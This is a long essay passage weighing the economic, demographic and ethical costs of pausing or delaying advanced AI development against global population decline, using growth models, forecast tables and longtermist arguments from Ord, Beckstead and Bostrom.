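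For the argument from population decline, the relevant delay is about five years rather than ten. That argument concerns AI that can do the work of missing researchers and care workers. In Plan A, such AI arrives by the mid-2030s, compared with the scenario's own date of 2030.

The economy would still grow very quickly during the slowdown, if the scenario's economics are right. Rodriguez and Cox, who introduce a podcast interview with Kokotajlo about the plan, report that it would roughly double every year, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Such a country would not be short of workers, though it would have other serious problems. The growth figures are very speculative, and if human-level AI were much less useful than it is in the scenario, stopping at that level would cost an aging country more.

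Since its forecasts moved to earlier dates, the group has shifted somewhat from Plan A as its first choice and now calls for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. If the negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they can without losing the race.

### Decades, or until a condition is met

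Other people propose a condition for ending the delay instead of a date. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The ban would cover only superintelligence, so companies could keep building weaker systems.

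*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. He thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Neither his condition for ending a pause nor the signers' includes an estimate of how long it would take to meet. A breakthrough in alignment could meet Christiano's within a few years, but the signers' also depends on public opinion, which might stay hostile however good the science became.

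Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the most detailed plan for a long halt, a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. Countries would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. This limit is well below the present frontier, at about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

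People could go on using existing models and building specialized AI, such as the software in self-driving cars.

The treaty would also ban research into better algorithms for general-purpose AI. Without that ban, the delay would be much shorter than the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if a dangerous capability now needs a thousand times more computing than the treaty allows, better algorithms would bring it within the limit in a little over six years.

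Scher and colleagues propose a halt that would last until conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous, "potentially decades". They suggest several tests for when it could end, including scientific agreement on how to align superintelligence and an alignment field with a years-long record of solving such problems.

They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. But nobody knows how hard alignment is, and they would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders can end early than for a short one that proves inadequate. They also expect governments to need years to deal with mass unemployment and the concentration of power, even if alignment turns out to be easy.

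The treaty and Plan A differ most over whether to use AI to solve alignment. Plan A would build human-level AI, keep it under guard and put it to work on the problem. Scher and colleagues would halt before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. They doubt that early human-level AI would be both trustworthy enough and clever enough to help, and call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble". (The AI Futures Project would still welcome their treaty as an alternative to its own deal.)

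This disagreement also affects how much the population argument counts against each plan. Under Plan A, AI starts replacing missing researchers within a decade. The treaty would allow specialized tools that help the remaining researchers, but until the halt ended it would prohibit AI that could take over their work entirely.

Although Alexander had a part in Plan A, he also wants a longer delay. In October 2026 he described a global pause "hopefully lasting decades". *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as most wanting a mutual pause that includes governments and, failing that, a pause among the companies that care most about alignment.

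### A ban with no end date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that a halt to large training runs must be "indefinite and worldwide". In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods and understanding would cause human extinction. If they are right, a few more years of the same research wouldn't make superintelligence safe.

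Their argument allows for a very different method, based on a much better understanding of how AI works, so an "indefinite" ban doesn't have to be permanent. But they don't say when to expect such a method, and critics fear that a ban of this kind would never end.

### How the delays compare with the decline

The table shows when delays of different lengths would end, compared with the forecast population peaks in 2056 (Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick) and 2084 (the UN). Each delay except Plan A is counted from the start of 2027.

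| Delay | Ends in | Compared with a 2056 peak | Compared with a 2084 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (60-day waits) | 2027 | 29 years before | 57 years before |
| 2 years (Amodei's upper figure) | 2029 | 27 years before | 55 years before |
| Plan A | 2040 | 16 years before | 44 years before |
| 30 years | 2057 | 1 year after | 27 years before |
| 50 years | 2077 | 21 years after | 7 years before |
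| No end date | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Delays of months or a few years are short compared with the time it takes for populations to shrink. Plan A would last long enough for the populations of some countries to shrink noticeably, but the world's population would still be growing when it ended.

The mismatch is smaller for a halt of several decades. Once East Asia's population is falling at its expected long-run rate, it could come close to halving twice during a fifty-year halt. Anyone who proposes such a halt has to count population decline among its downsides, as Alexander already does.

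An open-ended ban could last as long as the population decline. If it also kept AI from taking over research, Jones's ceiling on technology would apply in full. To defend their ban, Yudkowsky and Soares would then have to argue that even a permanent slowdown in progress is better than extinction.

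## What would a delay of a few years cost in lost growth?

A delay that ends decades before the population peaks can still be expensive, because the economy loses the growth that AI would have added during that time. If the number of researchers is falling during the delay, demographic drag also builds up. Of these two losses, only the drag comes from population decline, and it is very small over a few years.

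### The demographic drag

Jones's equation puts a number on it. Take the same values as before: *β* = 3, *λ* = 1, technology growing at 1% a year to begin with, and researchers shrinking by 1% a year. For a five-year delay, the calculation has four steps:

1. A constant research workforce does 5 years of research, measured at today's rate. A shrinking one does (1 − e^(−0.05))/0.01 = 4.877 years.
2. Jones's solution, (*A*/*A*₀)³ = 1 + 0.03 · *E*, turns these into 1.15 and 1.1463.
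3. The cube roots are 1.04769 and 1.04657, so technology grows by about 4.8% with a constant workforce and 4.7% with a shrinking one.
4. Dividing the smaller number by the larger gives 0.9989, a loss of 0.11%.

The missing research is 5 − 4.877 = 0.123 years, or a little over six weeks of work by today's researchers.

The table repeats the calculation for other delays. It is an illustration worked out from Jones's equation, not a published forecast.

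| Length of delay | Research missing, in time at today's rate | Technology lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 days | 0.005% |
| 5 years | 6 weeks | 0.11% |
| 10 years | 6 months | 0.37% |
| 20 years | 1.9 years | 1.2% |
| 50 years | 10.7 years | 4.5% |

The loss at first grows with roughly the square of the delay. The shortage of researchers starts at zero and reaches 1% after one year and about 5% after five, so it averages about 2.5% over the five years. That adds up to about an eighth of a year of lost work. Doubling the length of the delay also doubles the average shortage, so the loss is about four times as large.

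Over longer periods the loss grows more slowly than that. Ideas get harder to find, so each missing year of research would have produced less, and 1% of a smaller workforce is fewer people. Even so, the last five years of a fifty-year delay add about 0.6 percentage points to the loss, more than five times as much as the first five. Population decline is therefore a much stronger argument against extending a very long halt than against starting a short one.

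The five-year result doesn't depend much on the disputed parts of the model. If ideas did not get harder to find, the loss would be 0.12% instead of 0.11%. If much of the missing work would have been duplication (*λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 1.5), the loss would fall to about 0.06%.

Even these small numbers are too high for the world as a whole today, because the population is still growing and the number of researchers has been growing faster. Jones (2023) reports in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* that research employment rose by 2.1% a year in the United States between 2002 and 2014, and by 3.1% a year in fifteen EU countries over about the same period. He thinks worldwide research effort could keep rising for several decades as more people in China and India become researchers and entrepreneurs. The drag from a delay this decade may therefore be zero.

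### The growth that AI would have added

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gave a forecast to the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July 2026. His best guess is that American labor productivity growth will rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

Suppose that he is right, that the extra percentage point comes entirely from AI, and that a five-year delay removes all of it. With hours of work unchanged, output would be 7.7% above today's level after five years instead of 13.1%. Output would then be 4.8% lower than without the delay, a loss about 45 times as large as the demographic drag.

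The shortfall starts at zero and grows, so the output lost during the five years totals about 13% of one year's output, or roughly $4 trillion for the United States. If AI then adds its percentage point of growth as expected, the economy stays 4.8% below the path it would have followed without the delay and reaches each level of output about two years later.

Other forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ widely. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow by 2.5% a year, compared with the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically project for the medium run.

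They also asked about a world in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The forecast for that world was growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, according to the researchers' summary in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). In its account of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the economists gave such rapid progress a 14% chance.

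Economists at Anthropic modeled several possible futures in *Scenarios for our Economic Future*. Growth roughly doubles in the "substantial" scenario and reaches 15% a year in the extreme one, according to Ge (2026) in Yicai.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes forecasts that are even further apart. The paper converts economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect into only 0.12 percentage points of extra annual growth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that growth could reach 30% a year by the end of the decade.

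The next table shows the same five-year calculation for each forecast. Its last column divides the lost output by the demographic drag of 0.11%. The comparison is fair because income per person changes in proportion to technology in this version of Jones's model.

| Forecast | Yearly growth without AI's boost | Yearly growth with it | Output lost after five years | Multiple of the demographic drag |
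|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2.07% | 2.19% | 0.6% | 5 |
| Karger and colleagues, median | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 23 |
| Furman | 1.5% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 45 |
| Karger and colleagues, rapid progress | 1.7% | 3.5% | 8.4% | 78 |
| Anthropic, substantial | 2% | 4% | 9% | 86 |
| Anthropic, extreme | 2% | 15% | 45% | 420 |
| Aschenbrenner | 2.07% | 30% | 70% | 650 |

These losses are measured against a future with more AI, not against today. In the bottom row, an economy without the boom still grows by more than 10% over the five years.

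The rows are also not equally likely, and each is calculated as if the higher growth rate began on the first day of the delay. Karger and colleagues' 3.5%, for example, is a forecast for 2050, which is why that row uses the long-run baseline of 1.7%.

But the drag is smaller than the lost AI growth in every row, including the one based on Acemoglu, one of the best-known skeptics. A five-year delay would cost the economy little if Acemoglu is right and an extremely large amount if Aschenbrenner is. In either case, a fertility rate of 1.5 instead of 2.1 gives little reason to change that conclusion.

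The same is true in dollars. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, gives Anthropic's projections for January 2030. American GDP is $33.56 trillion without AI and $540 billion higher, at $34.10 trillion, in the "modest" scenario, where people use AI for only 4% of the economy's tasks. Four years of demographic drag, at the rate in the first table, would cost about $24 billion a year by then.

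In the extreme scenario GDP reaches $44.44 trillion, but most people would not get a third richer. Unemployment is nearly 12%, and workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Together, workers would earn about $20 trillion, almost exactly what they would earn without AI. A delay would therefore mostly cost the owners of capital, unless the government planned to tax them and share out the money. A delay could still hurt workers by postponing things like new medicines, which are worth more to people than they add to GDP.

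AI might also sustain growth without speeding it up. Jones points out that electricity, the internal combustion engine and semiconductors never pushed American growth above its long-run trend of about 2% a year. He suggests that each new technology may have kept the trend going, and that AI might do the same for a few more decades. In that case, a delay would slow growth. The calculation would be the same, but the growth rate without AI would be lower than the 2% used in most of the rows.

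### What would continue during a pause

The table of forecasts overstates the cost of most proposed pauses because it removes all of AI's contribution to growth for five years, even though people could keep using existing models during those pauses.

So far that contribution is hard to find in the economic statistics. In November, *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimated that building data centers has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the accompanying stock market boom. Those gains come from spending rather than from AI making people more productive. Furman believes a small productivity gain has begun, though the signs are "debatable and not large".

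In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues similarly think the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly reflects causes older than generative AI. They report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more skeptical. He told Yicai that the 2026 figures imply falling total factor productivity, the amount a country produces from a given number of workers and amount of equipment.

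AI use is low today, so wider use of existing models could still add a lot of growth during a pause. Furman told Yicai that perhaps 10% of companies have worked out how to use AI well and gained a lot from it. Most have not adopted it on a significant scale, and some are temporarily less productive because they have hired people to experiment with it. He expects the laggards to catch up, and says people are using only a small part of what existing models can do. On that view, the loss from a five-year pause would be much less than the 4.8% calculated from his forecast. If existing models could provide half of the extra growth, for example, the loss would be about 2.4%.

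Evidence from science is more encouraging than evidence from GDP, and it bears directly on the supply of ideas. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they spend most of this time on more research.

Saving seven hours in a forty-hour week means getting through about 17% more work, which is a lot compared with the demographic drag. To make up for five years of a workforce shrinking by 1% a year, AI would have to make the remaining researchers only about 2.5% more productive over the period. If all the world's researchers gained 17%, that would offset the decline in their numbers for the first sixteen years, using only models that already exist.

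That number is uncertain because scientists estimated their own time savings, which people are often bad at. The hours saved also may not lead to more discoveries. About 41% of those surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Respondents also spend a lot of time checking AI's output. If half of a project's time goes to laboratory experiments that AI can't speed up, AI can at most double the project's speed.

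But even a tenth of the reported gain would offset most of the drag on growth from a five-year delay. If a pause left existing models in use, researchers would still have a tool that already makes up for some of the decline in their numbers.

Much of the AI that scientists use is specialized for jobs such as predicting protein structures and forecasting the weather, and most proposals for a pause would let people keep building it. Codreanu and colleagues catalogued over 2,600 of these specialized models, and the scientists they surveyed used them about as much as coding assistants. General-purpose models help scientists use the specialized ones, for instance by writing code, but today's are already good at that.

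If a pause scared off investors, growth could slow quickly even with existing AI models still in use. Using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, Furman estimates that if the data center boom ended and the gains in AI stocks disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. That is far from a recession. The estimate comes from only one economic model, and investment might fall less than it assumes, since companies also need data centers to run existing AI models.

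### The gains that need stronger models

People who oppose a pause can accept all of this and still argue that the largest gains will come from models nobody has built yet. I think the evidence mostly supports that claim.

 The clearest case is research itself.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) includes scenarios for how much AI could accelerate research. According to a Korean summary of the report (2026), current AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, while AI that automated every step except physical work could multiply it by as much as 15 or 16. The report presents these figures as results of its assumptions, not as predictions.

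Jones's equation gives a rough idea of how much that difference could affect technology. Five years of research at double speed would raise technology by about 9%, and five years at fifteen times the speed would raise it by about 48%. A pause that held research at the lower speed would leave technology 26% below where it could have been. That figure is far too high for the whole economy, because most fields depend on physical experiments much more than statistics does, and nobody could speed up all research immediately. But even a small fraction of that gap would be many times larger than the demographic drag.

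Better models seem to help in ordinary office work too. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), an experiment with consulting, data analysis and management tasks, found that each year of progress in frontier models cut the time people needed by 8%. At that rate, a task that takes an hour with today's best model would take about 40 minutes with the best model five years from now. The paper estimates that language models could raise productivity by about 20% over a decade, in which case losing the first five years would cost roughly 9% of output. This estimate assumes that savings on the experimental tasks carry over to similar work across the economy.

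The forecasts at the bottom of the table depend most on stronger models. Anthropic's extreme scenario involves AI that improves itself and outperforms people at most knowledge work, which today's models can't do however widely companies adopt them. A pause would therefore leave intact much of the modest growth Furman expects but stop most of the explosive growth Aschenbrenner expects.

The explosive growth would also come from the kind of AI that worries supporters of a pause. Brown notes that Anthropic's scenarios leave out catastrophic risks, so their GDP figures for very powerful AI apply only if nothing goes terribly wrong.

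A lab might make up some of the lost progress after a pause, unless the policy also limited computing power. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast to develop AI, a lab resumes work with more computing power than it had when it stopped. It reaches the next milestone late by the full length of the pause, but reaches later ones faster than it otherwise would have, so the final delay is shorter than the pause. Output would also partly catch up, but the output forgone during the pause would still be lost.

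### Countries that are already aging

The costs of population decline are mostly decades away for the world as a whole. In Japan, Germany, Italy and Spain, deaths already outnumbered births when Jones wrote his 2022 paper. These countries have less time, and their immediate problem is a shortage of workers rather than ideas.

If a country's workforce shrinks by 1% a year and its population by 0.5%, and each worker's output stays the same, output per person would fall by about 2.5% in five years, 5% in ten and 14% in thirty. These losses come from having fewer workers per person, which makes them much larger than the demographic drag on technology.

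A delay to AI doesn't cause that decline, because the workers retire on the same dates whether or not companies train new models. The delay removes any growth AI would have added to offset the decline. If AI would have raised output per worker by 5% over the five years, output per person would have risen by about 2.5% instead of falling by 2.5%. The delay therefore costs the aging country about 5% of output per person, the same as it would cost a country with a stable population.

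The same 5% can still hurt an aging country more, because its government has to pay for pensions and old debts with fewer taxpayers. Missing a gain is also harder when incomes are falling than when they are rising. For a country close to a debt crisis, a five-year delay could matter a great deal, even though its effect on world technology would be negligible.

How much a pause would cost such a country also depends on which workers it lacks. Old people need physical care. Ge explains that in Anthropic's model, AI can automate a nurse's record-keeping and improve scheduling but can't do the hands-on work. The model leaves out robots. Nurses would keep any relief from paperwork that existing AI can provide during a pause. But if useful care robots need much stronger AI, a pause would delay them, which would hurt an aging country sooner than a young one.

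The effect of aging populations on research is less of a worry over a few years. Japan's research employment still grew by 0.5% a year between 2002 and 2015, down from 3.3% in the previous two decades. Even if the whole world's research workforce shrank by 2.4% a year, the long-run rate implied by a fertility rate of 1.0, a five-year delay would leave technology only about 0.25% below where it would otherwise be.

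A thirty-year halt would be more serious than a delay of a few years because it would last for most of a working life. In a country whose population is already shrinking, someone who was 35 when the halt began would be 65 when it ended, with fewer young workers to pay for their pension and perhaps no machines to make up for the missing workers.

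## Which benefits are postponed, and which are lost for good?

People who live through a five-year delay never get back the output they miss. But they are a small share of everyone who may ever live, so a delay could leave them much worse off and still make little difference to humanity's future as a whole. How much difference it makes to that future depends largely on what eventually ends it.

### Moving the whole path later

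Imagine a curve that shows how well humanity is doing each year. The area under the curve is the total good in humanity's future. Suppose this future lasts five decades, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a ten-year delay adds an extra decade at the starting level:

| | 1st decade | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | 15 |
| Delay, and the end moves too | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
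| Delay, and the end stays fixed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | – | 11 |

If humanity's end also moves back a decade, the total rises by 1, because humanity still lives through every decade it would have had, plus an extra one at the first level. If the end stays fixed, humanity never reaches its best decade, so it loses 5, gains 1 from the extra decade, and ends up 4 worse off.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, derives the general rule. Let *v*₀ be the good in a year now and *v*τ the good in a year at the very end. A delay of *d* years changes the total by about

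+*v*₀ · *d* if the end moves too, and

−(*v*τ − *v*₀) · *d* if the end is fixed.

He calculates this for an "advancement", which shifts the path earlier, and treats a delay as a negative advancement. Neither formula includes the length of the future, so the loss from a five-year delay is the same whether humanity lasts another thousand years or another billion, unless the longer future also reaches a higher level of value.

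Much depends on what would end humanity. The timing of an asteroid strike, a supervolcano or the sun burning out would not depend on human progress. A nuclear war, or an invention that kills everyone soon after someone makes it, would probably come later if progress came later. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), a version of Ord's argument without equations, compares faster progress toward such an invention to skipping a good early song on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer. The essay takes no position on which ending is more likely, though it notes that natural extinction risk is low and that progress seems to be adding larger risks.

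A real delay to AI would differ from this picture in two ways. First, the economy would keep growing during most proposed pauses instead of staying flat. Second, a pause would delay only the changes that depend on AI. Demographic change would continue, so if AI came five years late, it would reach a population that had aged and changed in size for five more years. If the delay started this decade, that population would be larger than today's, but older.

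The totals also don't show who loses. In the middle row of the table, people in the second to fifth decades are all worse off than they would have been without the delay, and the gain that makes up for their losses goes to people in the sixth.

### A delay is not a permanent slow-down

A five-year delay leaves humanity five years behind after a century, and still five years behind after a millennium. A permanent 5% cut in the speed of progress would also leave it five years behind after a century, but fifty years behind after a millennium. Ord calls this second change a slow-down, the opposite of a speed-up, which compresses the whole path instead of shifting it. (The AI slowdowns that people propose are meant to end, so they would cause delays in his sense.)

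Advanced AI might itself be a speed-up, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions seem to have been. If somebody will build it anyway, a pause only changes the date, so the whole speed-up should not be counted as lost. Ord makes the same point about farming, which began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably just brought it forward. Beckstead (2013) points out in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* that if Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later.

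Several companies in at least two countries are now trying to build advanced AI, so it looks more like farming, which several societies developed independently, than an invention only one person could have made. If there were a five-year pause, people would therefore lose five years of AI's benefits rather than all of them, unless the pause became a permanent ban.

### Does it matter when humanity gets there?

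Years before he called for a pause, Paul Christiano argued that faster progress does little for the very long run. Material progress has to stop eventually because the laws of physics limit what anyone can do with the available matter and energy. Even growth of 0.01% a year, kept up for ten million years, would multiply the economy by a number with over 400 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

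Once progress has ended, it hardly matters to the people alive then whether it took a century more or less. Christiano imagines replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. Life in the nineteenth century would have been much better, but afterwards the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner. He also thinks faster progress speeds up new dangers and the ability to cope with them at almost the same rate.

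He accepts that this generation is an exception, calling faster AI progress "a huge boon for this generation's welfare". His argument therefore supports patience only for someone who cares about distant descendants roughly as much as about people alive today.

Even for that person, the loss may not be small in absolute terms. Ord notes that the value of an advancement can grow with how large civilization eventually becomes. Five years is 0.0005% of a million-year future, but if people settle billions of planets, five years of their civilization could hold more good than all of history so far.

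Nick Beckstead (2013) compared the value of speed and safety numerically in his doctoral thesis. He gave humanity a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it did, a 1% chance of surviving for 100 trillion, which makes the expected future at least 10 billion years long. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is then worth 10,000 years, while he thought people could realistically speed up progress by a few decades at best. He admits that the probabilities are arbitrary, but the expected future would have to be about a hundred times shorter before speeding up progress was worth nearly as much as that reduction in risk.

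The speed of development can also change the risk of extinction, and this indirect effect may be larger than the direct one. Beckstead supposes that getting through the next century's development in 99 years instead of 100 would cut the chance of extinction in a nuclear war by one in a hundred million. That reduction would be worth 100 expected years, compared with the one year saved directly. He admits that someone else could produce an estimate pointing the other way, but he thinks the opposing effects are unlikely to cancel out exactly. Likewise, a pause's effect on the risk of extinction probably matters far more to the long run than its length does.

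### Astronomical waste

In his 2003 astronomical waste argument, Nick Bostrom described far greater losses from delay than any discussed here, but concluded that utilitarians should hardly worry about delay.

The supercluster of galaxies around the Milky Way has roughly 10^13 stars, all burning fuel that nobody uses. If each star could support 10 billion people, humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay in settling them. If the settlers were digital minds running on computers powered by those stars, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second. Even on the lower estimate, a five-year delay would lose more than a billion trillion potential lives.

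Extinction would prevent all of those lives, while a five-year delay would prevent only five years' worth. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. A utilitarian therefore has more reason to reduce the risk of extinction than to advance technology as fast as possible. Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

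The ratio is easy to derive. Suppose a settled universe would produce an amount of good *v* every year for *T* years. A delay of *d* years loses *v* · *d*, while an extra percentage point of survival gains 0.01 · *v* · *T*. The two are equal when

*d* = 0.01 · *T*.

If *T* is a billion years, *d* is 10 million years. The quantity *v* cancels out, so the number of people each star could support doesn't affect *d*. A bigger civilization makes delay and extinction worse in the same proportion.

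| How long the good future would last | Delay worth accepting to cut risk by one percentage point | Cut in risk that would justify a five-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 10 years | 0.5 percentage points |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years | 0.0005 percentage points |
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 0.0000005 percentage points |

The famous figure, in the bottom row, depends on strong assumptions. Humanity has to become very safe once it survives the present danger. If humanity still faced a 0.1% chance of extinction every year, it would last about 1,000 years on average, and the top row would apply.

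The calculation also gives welfare in the distant future the same weight as welfare today. Someone who discounted future welfare by 1% a year would accept a delay of only about one year for the same percentage point. The calculation also values a small chance of an enormous good at its full expected value. Many people find that hard to accept when the chance is one in a billion.

Even if we grant all of that, the ratio measures only how much a reduction in risk would be worth, not whether a delay would reduce risk. A five-year delay would not make AI any safer if nobody learned anything about alignment in that time, and a pause could make things worse if it let a more careless developer take the lead.

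Something can also be lost for good without extinction. Beckstead uses the term trajectory change for any lasting shift in how the future unfolds, even a small one. For example, the American constitution is now hard to change, but the men who wrote it could easily have written a different one. If the first country to build very powerful AI could set rules that lasted as long, changing which country came first might matter more than the years lost to a delay. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is partly about this, and it can count for or against a delay depending on whom the delay holds back.

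### Deaths during a delay

All of this will seem irrelevant to someone who takes the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of particular people, mainly those alive now. On that view, we owe nothing to the potential settlers of distant stars, and the main harm of waiting is that people die during the delay.

A delayed cure can't help people who die before it arrives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths at about 170,000 a day, which comes to some 62 million a year. IndexMundi's *World Deaths Clock*, which uses UN projections, gives a slightly higher figure of 63.1 million.

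It would be a mistake, though, to count everyone who dies during a delay as a victim of it. Most people who die in the next few years would die whatever AI companies did. The table shows how much the toll depends on the share of deaths that AI would eventually prevent:

| Length of delay | All deaths in that time | Toll if AI would prevent 1% of deaths | Toll if 10% | Toll if 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
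| 126 days (60-day waits) | 22 million | 0.2 million | 2.2 million | 20 million |
| 5 years | 316 million | 3.2 million | 32 million | 284 million |
| 10 years | 631 million | 6.3 million | 63 million | 568 million |

The last column roughly shows what would happen if AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the case Bostrom models. That would take a cure for aging, and nobody knows whether one is possible. The first column might be closer if AI mostly improved treatments for a few diseases. A discovery alone doesn't save everyone it could, because many people still die of illnesses that doctors already know how to treat.

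The time needed for trials and rollout would not reduce these death tolls much, but it would change who dies and when. Bostrom himself doubts that AI systems just short of human level would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need extensive trials and then more time to reach patients around the world. Much more capable AI might design better drugs very quickly, but researchers would still have to wait to see whether patients lived longer.

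Suppose that AI arrives in 2030, that its first treatments reach patients ten years later, and that they take another twenty years to reach everyone who needs them. By then they prevent 10% of all deaths, or 6.3 million a year. A five-year delay moves every one of those dates back by five years:

| Year | Extra deaths so far because of the delay |
|---|---|
| 2035 | 0 |
| 2045 | 4 million |
| 2055 | 20 million |
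| 2065 | 32 million |

In this example, the delay from 2030 to 2035 causes no deaths during those years. The people who die because of it die between 2040 and 2065, and many of them are middle-aged and healthy today. The lost benefit eventually adds up to five full years of prevented deaths, because the whole rollout happens five years later.

This probably overstates the toll of most proposed pauses, because it assumes that nobody would find the treatments without the delayed AI. Researchers would still have existing and specialized models, and might find some of the treatments with them over several decades.

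A count of deaths also leaves out how much life each person loses. Life expectancy at age 65 has risen from 11 years in 1950 to 18 today, according to Inter Press Service, a gain of about a month each year. If AI doubled that pace, a person turning 65 would lose between five and six months of life to a five-year delay. If AI cured aging, someone who died just before the cure could lose centuries. Most of the disagreement about how many lives would be lost to a delay is about which of these outcomes to expect.

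Safety still matters on the person-affecting view, since extinction would kill everyone alive. With 8.2 billion people in the world, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. To save more lives than it lost, a five-year delay would have to cut the risk by about 0.4 percentage points if AI would prevent 10% of deaths, or by about 3.5 points if AI would prevent 90%.

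Those requirements are much more demanding than the 0.0000005 points that were enough for a utilitarian considering a billion-year future, but they could be met, at least in the view of people who put the risk from AI at 10% or more. Bostrom drew the same contrast in his 2003 paper, writing that a utilitarian who counts all possible lives should always choose safety over speed, but one who counts only actual people has to balance the two.

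### People who are never born

Population decline adds another group, people who are never born because fertility is low. Geruso and Spears calculated in *With a Whimper* that if world fertility fell to 1.66, the American rate in 2020, and stayed there, fewer than 30 billion people would be born from now on. About 120 billion people have been born so far, so about four-fifths of everyone who will ever live would already have been born. In an illustrative scenario from the philosopher William MacAskill, Earth supports a population of 10 billion for 500 million years, which adds up to about 50 million billion lives.

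Geruso and Spears want to show how soon humanity could become small enough to be fragile, though they don't expect the decline to continue until the last couple has one child. Births would fall from around 140 million in 2022 to under 10 million a year by 2445, or by 2270 if the whole world had South Korea's fertility. A population that small could struggle to deflect an asteroid, for example, because deflecting one costs the same however many people pay for it. A 0.1% tax on 10 billion people raises more than a 50% tax on 10 million equally rich people.

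Whether the missing people are themselves a loss depends on one's ethical view. On the person-affecting view they are not, because nobody misses out. Low fertility is bad on that view only if it harms people who do exist, for instance by leaving old people without carers. On an impersonal view, which also counts the good of people who may or may not come to exist, billions of missing lives can be an enormous loss. Some impersonal views, however, count an extra life as good only if it goes well enough.

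This makes it hard to count both the dying and the unborn against a pause. The person-affecting view gives great weight to deaths during a delay but none to the unborn. An impersonal view can count the unborn, but it then has to count everyone who would never exist if humanity went extinct, so the possible gain in safety usually matters far more than the delay. Someone could combine the two views, but would have to say how much weight each one gets.

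It is also unclear whether earlier AI would lead to more births. Geruso and Spears say that nobody really knows why fertility has fallen almost everywhere. If children have become too expensive or too much work, richer parents with robots to do the housework might have more children. But Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden each spend about twice as large a share of their income on family benefits as the United States. In 2019, Denmark and Sweden had the same fertility rate as the United States, 1.70, and Norway and Finland had lower ones. Fertility has also fallen for decades while incomes have risen, so an AI boom could just as easily lead to fewer births.

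Some people hope for a more direct solution, such as artificial wombs and robot nannies. Geruso and Spears don't think anyone should be confident of getting these within 300 years, and warn that "depopulation could win the race". They may be too cautious about the technology, given how quickly AI has improved since they wrote. But even on their timescale, a five-year delay would take up less than 2% of the 300 years.

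A delay would do more lasting damage if AI were what brought fertility back to replacement. Each further five years of waiting would leave about 6% fewer people when the decline stopped if population were by then halving every 60 years, and about 11% fewer if it were halving every 30 years. Geruso and Spears suggest that humanity might at best stabilize its numbers and never raise them again. In that case those lives would be lost for good, which would be a huge loss to anyone who gives moral weight to people who might never exist. Ord shows that making every future year 6% worse is as bad as reducing humanity's chance of survival by 6%.

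That result depends on the delay coming when population is already falling fast. World fertility is still close to replacement, so a five-year delay now would leave a much smaller shortfall. The result also depends on the population never growing again. If AI could raise fertility to replacement, it might be able to raise it slightly further, and growth of 0.1% a year would make up a 6% shortfall in about 60 years.

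## How do models weigh waiting against safer AI?

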